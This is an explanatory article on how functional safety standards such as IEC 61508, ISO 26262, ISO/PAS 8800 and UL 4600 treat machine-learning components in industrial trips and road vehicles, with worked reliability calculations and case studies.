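| Entry in Table A.2 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
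|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The AI entry covers software that predicts or corrects faults in a system while it runs, such as a program that works out how to keep a plant safe after a sensor fails. A pedestrian detector does neither, so the entry doesn't rate it. Even for fault correction, Lundteigen explains in the same text that developers may use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it.

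In dynamic reconfiguration, a system rearranges itself during operation. TR 5469 relates this entry to robots that keep adjusting their weights as they work and distinguishes them from products that receive controlled updates. It describes both entries as under review for future editions.

Lundteigen's reading is more accurate in practice. The 2010 edition also lists properties that a software design should have, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Lundteigen considers each of these difficult to achieve with AI. A developer who wanted to use a neural network in a SIL 3 function would face no explicit ban, but would therefore struggle to convince an assessor.

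### How much of ISO 26262 carried over

The best-known attempt to measure the mismatch for cars is by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They examined the 2011 edition, whose software part lists 75 techniques by their count, and assumed that developers would use machine learning only for individual units within an ordinary program. They then sorted the 34 techniques for such units into three groups:

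- **Usable as they are.** Most of these, such as testing values at the edge of the allowed range, don't depend on how the unit works inside. Deliberately injecting faults also works, for example by changing weights at random.
- **Usable after adaptation.** One example is the walk-through, in which people go through the design step by step.
- **Not applicable.** A rule against using one variable name for two purposes means nothing for a set of weights.

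About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply to machine learning. Many highly recommended techniques applied unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where they matter less.

The 40% figure is a rough guide to the size of the problem, because it depends on the researchers' judgement and counts a rule about variable names the same as a code inspection. Losing inspection is more serious because it removes a way to find mistakes, while a naming rule is irrelevant to a network that has no variable names.

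Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 follow-up is more informative because it separates the causes. They assessed 83 methods, counted highly recommended ones double, and calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would still work if one assumption failed:

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable logic | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but unreadable logic | 26% | 97% |

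Unreadable logic hardly affects testing, but about half of testing depends on having a specification. A pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and readable logic, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing could remain (the lower figure in each column).

### What became of the recommendations

These papers are now partly of historical interest, because the rules and the technology have both changed. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added no specific requirements for machine learning, but other documents have taken up several of the proposals:

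| Proposal from 2017 or 2018 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Cover hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a driver trusting the car too much | ISO 21448 (2022) covers them, separately from ISO 26262 |
| Specify the training data and look for faults peculiar to machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives rules for AI in road vehicles, including its data |
| Describe techniques by their purpose instead of their details | Partly adopted: assessors may judge whether the work meets the standard's objectives, but the lists of techniques remain |
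| Use ordinary programming wherever a complete specification is possible | Not a requirement of ISO 26262 |
| Discourage "end-to-end" networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands | Not a requirement of ISO 26262, and companies such as Tesla and Wayve have moved towards such networks |

The end-to-end proposal has proved the least accurate as a prediction, but the reason for it still holds. In a conventional design, assessors can examine the pedestrian detector separately from the route planner. Salay and colleagues argued that any such parts inside an end-to-end network emerge during training and can change arbitrarily with the next training run, which would leave an assessor with no stable parts to examine.

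### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If engineers can't check the weights by reading them, they might instead run the network until its record proves it safe. How long would that take? Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test must last long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

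e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software, but its limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is a convenient benchmark. Showing that software meets this limit takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

| Test fleet | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One car, running day and night | 34,000 years |
| 1,000 cars, one hour a day each | 820 years |
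| 1 million cars, one hour a day each | 300 days |

One dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, and two raise it to 6.3 × 10⁸.

The last row may be feasible for a large carmaker, but it requires a million cars, so the product would already be on sale. The carmaker could run the network in the background without letting it control the brakes. It would then need another way to find out when the network missed somebody, because a missed pedestrian who stays on the pavement causes no accident to record. If the company notices only one dangerous miss in ten, it needs ten times as many hours. The 61508 Association expects anyone who relies on a record of past use to allow for faults that users never reported.

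Tests on stored images are faster but prove much less. By the same formula, a network that finds all of 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. If a car passes ten pedestrians an hour, that allows one miss every 100 hours, a million times the yardstick. Most of those misses would be harmless. A camera also takes many pictures of each person, but the pictures are not independent. If dark clothing hides somebody in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next. Multiplying the error rates of successive frames therefore underestimates the chance of missing that person, just as ignoring shared causes underestimates the chance that two sensors fail together.

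### Why updates and new conditions weaken the evidence

The calculation assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A carmaker that updates the network every month collects only about 30 million hours per version from its million cars. Even if no failures occur, those hours can only show that the failure rate is below about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is ten times the yardstick.

The 61508 Association's guide allows engineers to add up the hours from several releases of existing software only if they have a quantitative justification for treating the releases as one. With ordinary code, engineers can often show that a change to one unit does not affect the others. But retraining a network can change every weight, and Salay and colleagues note that even retraining on the same data may produce a very different network. The new version may be better on average and still miss a kind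 of pedestrian that the old one detected.

Hardware manufacturers have a milder form of this problem. Lundteigen mentions a suggestion by the certification company Exida that a device needs 30 million hours of use, in at least ten different applications, before its record is sufficient. Lundteigen adds that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate this data.

A change in driving conditions can weaken the evidence as much as an update can. Suppose the fleet completes its 300 million hours without a failure, but only 1% of them were at night in the rain. Those 3 million hours support a failure rate of only 10⁻⁶ per hour in such conditions. If the company then sells the car where 20% of driving is at night in the rain, the evidence supports an overall rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 20 times the yardstick, even though the car has not changed and has never failed.

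Clothing, vehicles and streets also change over time in places where the car already drives. The guide therefore requires the planned use to be similar to the use that produced the record. This similarity is easier to judge for a pressure sensor than for a camera on a public road.

### Whether ordinary software has the same problem

Defenders of machine learning can reply that nobody has tested complex conventional software for 300 million hours before release either. IEC 61508 lets developers claim a failure target for software by meeting the standard's requirements, so a program's SIL 3 rating does not mean that anyone measured its failure rate. Salay and Czarnecki similarly say that ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to make errors acceptably rare.

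Readable code does not guarantee safety either, as the unresolved dispute over Toyota's throttle software showed. Some tasks also have no good conventional alternative to machine learning. A hand-written program for recognising pedestrians would probably miss more of them than a trained network does, even if it were well documented.

This reply is right that, in testing, it would be unfair to demand proof of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour from a neural network and accept a well-documented process from everyone else. It is less convincing about the process itself. The claim for ordinary software depends on specifications, reviews and coverage measurements, which have often found mistakes before they hurt anyone. Learned weights undermine those checks, so a developer can't draw the same conclusion about a neural network without finding something to replace them.

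Salay and Czarnecki (2018) wrote that there was not yet consensus on most good practices in machine learning. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) still called it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical systems. Rigorous development could in principle justify trust in a neural network as it does in a program, but engineers first have to agree on what counts as rigorous.

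## Rules for machine learning in industrial safety systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies uses of AI, including neural networks, by their role in a system and by how far existing safety methods can cover them. The report is guidance and, as the certification company exida (2025) points out, contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. Its classification table is only an example.

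### Usage levels and technology classes

The edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards lists six usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make the system's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make those decisions, for example because it only looks for faults |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
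| B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, where no automated decision-making is possible |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

B1 and B2 are loosely worded. On a plausible reading, an AI tool that writes the trip's program is at B1, and one that only suggests extra test cases is at B2.

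The AI technology class describes how well engineers can check the technology. In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. A formula that predicts pressure from three temperatures can be in class I even if a computer learned its coefficients from data, as long as engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. In classes II and III, existing standards cover only part of the work. Engineers can identify additional methods for the rest in class II, but not in class III.

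A product usually has parts in more than one class. The code that runs a neural network can be in class I, while the learned model is more likely to be in class II or III.

The two scales together show what a developer can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts and add requirements suited to the case | No known set of methods reduces the risk enough |
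| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

Class makes no difference at level D because the barrier around the AI provides the protection. The AI may even keep learning during operation at this level, while at all other levels it may learn only during development. A model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, and it may get better at common situations while handling rare, dangerous ones poorly.

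Even a model with fixed weights can receive unfamiliar data, for example when the operator installs new sensors or the seasons change the readings. TR 5469 calls this data drift.

For class II, developers work through three stages: collecting the data, training the model and running it. At each stage they choose the properties they need, find methods that can achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. For a network that reads temperatures, one property might be resistance to sensor noise. The method could be to add errors of up to 1% to the test readings, and the criterion could be that no decision changes. The developers must then argue that meeting all these criteria makes the risk tolerable.

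That argument is the difficult part, and TR 5469 gives no number or test that separates class II from class III. The boundary depends on which methods are known, so an unchanged model could move from class III to class II. Two competent assessors could also put the same model in different classes, much as experts disagree about ASILs.

### Three ways to use a neural network in one plant

Suppose a company wants a neural network to close the feed valve when it detects the start of a runaway reaction. The network makes the safety decision, so it is at level A1. Its class depends heavily on its inputs. If it uses four sensor readings and engineers divide the range of each into 100 steps, a computer running 100,000 tests a second can try all 100 million combinations in about 17 minutes. Engineers would still need the right answer for each combination, perhaps from a simulation of the reaction,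 and a limit on how much the output can change between steps. With both, they would have a good case for class II. If the network instead used camera images of the vessel, nobody could test every possible image, and class III would be more likely.

A network that only supports diagnostics is at level A2. It might time the shut-off valve's movement and report when the valve starts to stick. TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnostic, and the single-channel trip from earlier sections shows why. That trip has five dangerous failures per million hours, and self-tests detect four of them. If the network is responsible for detecting two of those four and stops doing so, the rate of undetected failures triples. The trip's average probability of failure on demand then rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 1.3 × 10⁻², which moves it from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1, even though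 the network makes no safety decisions. If the network only gives maintenance staff an extra warning that no calculation relies on, its failure matters much less, and level C may fit better.

An AI optimiser that adjusts the feed to increase production can make an accident more likely, even if the plant has a conventional trip that doesn't depend on the optimiser. The optimiser may keep the pressure just below the limit because the plant produces most there. If dangerous pressure then arises once a year instead of once in ten years, the vessel will burst ten times as often with the same trip. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as an example of level C.

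To claim level D, the company would need to stop the optimiser from affecting both the trip's equipment and the job the trip has to do. Separate hardware would prevent the optimiser from disturbing the trip's program, and a conventional limit on the feed rate could keep demands on the trip within the number assumed in the hazard analysis. A class III optimiser is acceptable at level D but has no accepted route at level C.

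Level D is also attractive for tools that advise people. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), on AI that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak, notes that developers can already build level D systems with existing measures. However, if the safety calculation takes credit for operators acting on such a prediction, the AI affects safety and level D no longer applies.

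### What the third edition of IEC 61508 does with the classes

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes from TR 5469 to define its scope and leaves the detailed requirements to another document. This differs somewhat from two earlier forecasts. In 2022, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German occupational safety commission KAN, reported that the revision would not deal with AI. In 2025, exida expected the revision to turn TR 5469 into requirements.

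IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to software in class I. It applies to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. The draft's scope doesn't list class III, so a developer could not use the standard to justify a class III model in a safety function.

A note in the same draft allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including Class III. Buyers should therefore check whether a SIL claim covers only the hardware, because a "SIL 3" processor could run a neural network without random faults while the network still gives wrong answers.

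The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear about which classes it covers. It lists class I, then a semicolon, then classes II and III, with words apparently missing, so it could mean all three classes or only class I. Covering all three would conflict with Part 1. The cross-references between the drafts also don't match. Part 1 cites clause 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the definition of one class, but in IEC's draft of Part 4 that clause is about a way of verifying software tools.

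IEC confirms in its summary of the final text of Part 1 that the scope includes a clarification about AI and refers to external guidance. The only binding clauses it cites on this point concern human factors and security, not AI.

IEC's list of significant changes to Part 3 has no item on AI. It mentions guidance on "data driven systems", but this probably doesn't refer to machine learning, because the corresponding annex in IEC's 2025 draft is about systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a standard controller with a plant's own settings. The new Annex H on development tools is more relevant to AI, because an AI tool at level B that helps write or test safety software would probably have to meet its requirements.

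### The missing specification for class II

The plan for class II depends on TS 22440, which was not finished when voting on IEC 61508 closed. A technical specification can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC publish one when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full standard.

ISO/IEC deleted the original single project on 6 May 2024 and replaced it with the three parts of TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements, which developers are to use together with functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. One joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing all three. According to ISO/IEC's records, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper from October still describes TS 22440 as a committee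 draft.

IEC 61508 could therefore appear in early 2027 with a reference to requirements that have not yet been published. Developers of class II systems would have to work from TR 5469 and drafts, and agree with their assessor on what is sufficient. This is much the same as today, except that the current edition has no such reference.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) criticize TR 5469 in *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. They seem right, at least, that a standard for safe AI is not close.

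### Human supervisors in TR 5469

If engineers can't fully check a model, a company might ask a person to approve the model's decisions. Clause 8.2 of TR 5469 calls this person a "supervisor", a role that can be filled by a technical function or by a human who intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges decisions. Companies can give a human supervisor a simulation that shows the likely outcome of each option.

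But according to the clause, a human may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a car drives slowly because it has detected black ice, a thin, almost invisible layer on the road. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes control.

Whether a supervisor helps depends on how often they spoil correct decisions as well as how often they catch wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes one wrong decision in 1,000, and a supervisor corrects nine out of ten of those but also reverses one in 200 of the correct ones. The share of wrong decisions is then:

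(0.001 × 0.1) + (0.999 × 0.005) = 0.0051

That is five times as many as without the supervisor. The supervisor would improve the result only if they reversed fewer than about one in 1,100 correct decisions, which is a demanding standard for someone with less information than the machine.

Better information helps a supervisor only if it comes from a source other than the network and its sensors. A supervisor who sees the same sensor readings as the network, or only the network's conclusion, will often make the same mistake. Companies can also limit what the supervisor may do. If stopping the plant is safe, a supervisor who can only stop it cannot repeat the driver's mistake.

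### Where EU law requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act takes a more favourable view of human supervision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
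- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so a neural network could close a feed valve without approval. The requirement to allow overrides suits a safety function less well, because an operator who reverses a correct trip could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. However, the override is required only as "appropriate and proportionate", which probably allows a manufacturer to give operators a stop button but no easy way to keep the valve open.

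The Act does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at an office door.

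Requiring two people to confirm a match makes sense because there is usually time for it, and not acting on a match is often safer for the person identified. The two reviewers aren't fully independent, though, if they look at the same blurred photograph. In a runaway reaction, there usually isn't time for two people to approve a response, and not acting is rarely the safer choice.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two dates, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. With the Machinery Regulation, the calendar is now:

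| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for AI safety components in regulated products that need outside certification, such as lifts and many pressure-safety devices |

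A pressure trip that relies on a neural network could fall under the last date if a manufacturer sells it as a certified safety device.

In the May 2026 deal that led to the amendment, the European Parliament and the Council agreed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

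That regulation covers most machines sold in the EU, from presses to industrial robots, but not road vehicles, aircraft or seagoing ships. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The machine must not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

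The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model with frozen weights counts. On a narrow reading, the outside assessment would apply only to models that keep learning after sale, which TR 5469 excludes from safety functions. The older report on machine learning by CEN (2022), the European standards body, is of little help to machine builders because it doesn't cover safety systems with AI, such as sensors that detect people.

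The most explicit rule on human supervision covers autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks. Where relevant, they need a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous situations and lets that person stop or restart the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run while that function is inactive. The supervisor is again an extra barrier, since they don't approve each movement and the machine's own safety functions have to work without them.

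### Whether learned models belong in safety functions

Kindermann is head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and takes part in the work on TS 22440. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) wrote that after an accident today, an engineer who had used AI in a safety function would have to explain why they took the risk. One day, an engineer might instead have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented the accident. Some people think that day will never come, and others think it has already come for simpler tasks with fewer inputs.

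Supporters of class II can point to hazards that no simple limit captures. A trip responds when the pressure passes 10 bar, but a network might detect a runaway reaction minutes earlier from a pattern across several temperatures. Companies are also already adopting AI. The proposal for TS 22440 published by BSI argues that existing standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes it difficult for industry to adopt AI. Clear rules could also improve the systems that companies build anyway. Kindermann describes people who put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely, and would ask them about their requirements, version control and proof that the concept works.

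Opponents can answer that the proof is missing. By the same calculation as for driver trials, a SIL 2 claim that a network misses fewer than one runaway reaction in 100 requires 299 independent emergencies without a miss, and even a SIL 1 claim of one in ten requires 29. A plant that has one such emergency every ten years will never have that many, so the evidence has to come from simulations or other plants, and somebody must show that these resemble the plant in question. Conventional trips rarely have such a record either, but engineers can check their logic.

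A company can often get much of the benefit without settling this dispute by leaving the conventional trip in place and having the network send a stop signal earlier. Suppose dangerous pressure would arise once in ten years, and the trip fails on 4.4 demands in 1,000. The vessel would then burst about once in 2,300 years. If the network stops four out of five of these events early, the vessel would burst about once in 11,400 years. If the network is useless, the rate remains once in 2,300 years, which the plant was designed to tolerate.

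This works only as long as nobody uses the extra safety to justify relaxing other safeguards. After a few years without incidents, a manager may want to count the network's contribution and test the trip less often, or operators may stop watching the temperatures themselves. The network's false alarms also reduce production, and each unnecessary shutdown and restart can add risk.

There is little reason to replace a simple limit with a learned model in a pressure trip. The case for class II is much stronger where no conventional function can do the job, such as recognising people around a mobile robot, and where the developer claims only a modest reduction in risk. Banning class II in those cases would leave workers to rely on a fence, if the job allows one, or on their own attention, rather than on a better-verified safety function.

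## Rules for machine learning in road vehicles

A car with automatic emergency braking may miss a pedestrian because a part has failed, because its camera can't see well enough, or because its neural network never learned to recognise such a person. A different document governs each cause:

| Why the car missed the pedestrian | Document | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changed one of the network's weights | ISO 26262 | An error-detecting code that reveals the change |
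| Low sun dazzled a camera that was working as specified | ISO 21448 | A radar as a second sensor, or limits on when the system may operate |
| The training images included no wheelchair users | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements that name wheelchair users, and a search for similar gaps |

ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed, and foreseeable misuse by drivers. Developers look for functional insufficiencies, which are limits in performance or gaps in the specification, and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun. They know some of these conditions at the start and discover others in simulations, on test drives or after release.

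The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is clearest when a driver supervises the car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first eyes-off driving system, and explains the boundary using a simpler lane-keeping system. No driver can control a violent steering movement, so preventing one requires an ASIL D safeguard, though a simple limit on steering force is enough. The driver will probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so that hazard usually rates QM, which means ISO 26262 adds no requirements and ISO 21448 applies instead. Developers might accept one such drift in 1,000 hours, which they could demonstrate by driving about 3,000 hours without one.

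Without a supervising driver, this division no longer works, because the software that detects lanes or pedestrians must both be free of faults and perform well enough.

A QM rating can also mislead developers. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a car on an ordinary road that mistakenly locates itself on the motorway alongside and offers hands-off driving. The researchers, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, rate this S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. But ISO 21448 requires developers to examine the remaining risk of any event that could injure someone and is not controllable in general.

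### What ISO/PAS 8800 changes, and whether a model can have an ASIL

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. It adapts and extends both older standards for AI. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements, and it does not use that report's usage levels or technology classes.

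*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the testing company UL Solutions, identifies the adapted parts of ISO 26262 as Parts 4, 6 and 8, which cover system development, software and supporting processes. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary code around the model, such as a program that resizes camera images, stays under ISO 26262.

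A trained model inherits the ASIL of any safety requirement it has to meet. If "detect pedestrians in time to stop" is an ASIL B requirement and only a neural network can meet it, the network has to be developed to ASIL B. But there is no agreed set of methods that makes a model good enough for ASIL B. ISO considers it impossible to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptable, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. A model's ASIL therefore indicates how much safety depends on the model, but not how often the model is wrong. Many developers prefer to put the strictest requirements on a simpler monitor, which the next section covers.

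### From a stop sign to a safety argument

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by BSI, applies the main steps to a network that detects stop signs. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From that number, the braking distance and the camera's frame rate, they derive three requirements for the network:

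- detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames
- avoid reporting a stop sign that does not exist in more than 99% of frames
- place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

At 30 frames a second, the second requirement allows a false stop sign roughly every three seconds, so the car has to combine evidence from several frames before it brakes. If the network can't meet a requirement in some conditions, its developers must tell the vehicle's engineers, who can add another sensor or restrict where the car drives itself.

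The developers then turn the three requirements into a score they can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and position errors, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The developers have to justify this minimum, because a good result on one requirement can hide a poor result on another.

Developers next choose an architecture. They must justify the type of AI they use and add measures against its remaining errors. In the example, a program rejects images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state. Developers must also check whether the network could behave differently on the car's processor than on the development computers.

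The data need their own requirements, each traceable to a safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, developers have about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, all from German roads, for a car that will drive in Britain. They remove the signs that Britain does not use, but the data still lack British signs that are not found on German roads.

Covering every condition is harder still. The example uses three or four levels each of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each kind of sign in each combination would require about 74,000 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations never occur, but the developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they generate artificial ones.

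People who did not develop the model put together a separate set of test images for verification. The images include conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Every test must have a pass or fail criterion. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze setting reaches 0.5, but someone still has to show how thick a real fog that setting represents. Validation then checks whether the network meets the original three requirements as part of the complete system.

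Each step adds claims and evidence to an assurance argument, which forms part of the car's safety case. For example, the claim that the network works in fog depends on a test with artificial haze, which assumes that the haze resembles fog. A reviewer can challenge the test or the assumption.

After release, the carmaker has to keep collecting data from the road and checking whether the safety argument still holds. Abbaspour and colleagues note that a retrained network needs approval before it goes into cars.

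### A neural network that estimates battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE explored how an independent assessor could evaluate a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The system has no camera or radar, so they used ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

If the estimate is too low, the car may continue charging a full battery. The cells can then overheat and, in the worst case, go into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. The researchers consider the most severe hazard to be battery gas entering the passenger compartment. They assign no ASIL, but a high one seems likely because the gas could kill people and a driver may not notice it in time.

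They divide the safety work between the network and a conventional monitor, which uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway. Three concerns remain for the network:

- noticing during operation when a signal freezes or oscillates
- giving the expected answers to fixed test patterns
- responding properly to sensor readings outside the valid range

The experiments addressed the second concern. The researchers took an existing network that estimates a battery's charge from the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. Each reading is scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64 binary digits, or bits. In each test, they fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the network's estimates with its estimates from the correct data. Testing 62 of the bits at both values for all three inputs takes 372 runs.

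A single stuck bit can greatly change a number. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6. If the tenth bit sticks at 0, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.05.

| Faulty input | Effect on the estimates | Where a bit stuck at 1 had the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Largest | Below about 44% charge |
| Current | Medium | Above about 73% charge |
| Temperature | Smallest | Below about 33% charge |

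Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the faulty temperature data changed the estimates least. The network gives each input a different weight, so an assessor can't predict the danger from the size of the input error alone. The researchers conclude that the monitor needs to detect such faults. A simple range check would catch the reading of 1.6 but not the reading of 0.05, which could be genuine.

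The study shows how to test such a network but does not show that this one is safe. It sets no limit on how wrong an estimate may be, so the network could not fail a test, and the researchers left testing the monitor for future work. They also used data from discharging, although overcharging is the main danger. They expect similar results for charging, which is plausible for stuck bits.

The tests also cover only faulty input. The network performs well at 25 °C, but cold weather or an ageing battery could produce correct readings unlike anything in its training data. ISO/PAS 8800 exists largely to address the kind of failure such readings can cause, and finding it would take different tests.

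### UL 4600's safety case for cars without a driver

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole automated vehicle. Philip Koopman, who testified in the Toyota trial, led the work on it. The developer must write a safety case for the vehicle and have it independently assessed. UL 4600 lists many topics that the safety case has to address, from unusual pedestrians to worn sensors, but it doesn't prescribe a design, a number of test miles or an accident rate. Developers can use their work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence.

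UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human intervention, so developers can't rely on a driver to correct the system's mistakes, as they can under ISO 26262. It also requires developers to consider the other things drivers do, such as noticing smoke in the car or a door that isn't shut. A driverless car needs another way to deal with both.

The safety case still depends on what other people do. If the car is safe only when a technician cleans its sensors every day, the developer needs evidence that technicians will do so.

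This approach suits new technology but relies heavily on the assessor, who could be as careless as the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft.

### What the next editions are expected to change

The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably address machine learning directly. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) describes an early plan to adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration, add guidelines for training data and align the standard with ISO/PAS 8800. The published text may differ. Omnex reported in July 2026 that Part 6 had received about 300 comments on the first draft, more than any other part. Omnex also listed the validation of neural networks and the handover from car to driver among the gaps that the committees still had to address.

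The edition may also arrive sooner than Omnex forecast. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), the hardware part, shows that a 12-week vote on the enquiry draft began on 14 October 2026, about a year earlier than Omnex expected.

ISO plans to turn ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, into a series of full standards, and it registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any type of AI, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Developers will probably have to use the 2024 document for several more years.

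### Weaknesses that the documents cover only partly

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compared nine documents, including the EU's AI Act, against five weaknesses of deep neural networks. These networks can fail in unfamiliar situations, need a lot of computing power, give no readable reasons for their outputs, report impossible things such as a pedestrian floating in the air, and change their answer after a tiny change to the image. Only UL 4600 addressed all five weaknesses, though the researchers considered ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guide to the risks of machine learning.

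ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. General requirements will last longer than advice about one kind of network. The comparison also records only whether a document addresses a weakness, not whether its advice works. But most carmakers use deep networks to detect pedestrians, so developers still need detailed guidance from another source.

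*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for cars that use large language models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. One method it suggests, retraining with human or AI feedback, is expensive. A carmaker may also buy the model from another company and be unable to examine how it works. For now, carmakers can avoid much of the problem by giving language models no control over steering or braking.

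*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for not fully addressing systems that learn while they drive. This gap is easier to defend because nobody yet has a good way to approve a model that changes itself on the road. Such a model also can't comply if every changed model needs approval before it goes back into use.

### The missing numerical limits

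None of these documents states how often a network may miss a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, developers choose a principle, such as requiring the automated car to cause less harm than human drivers, and derive their own targets from it. Developers under commercial pressure may choose lenient targets.

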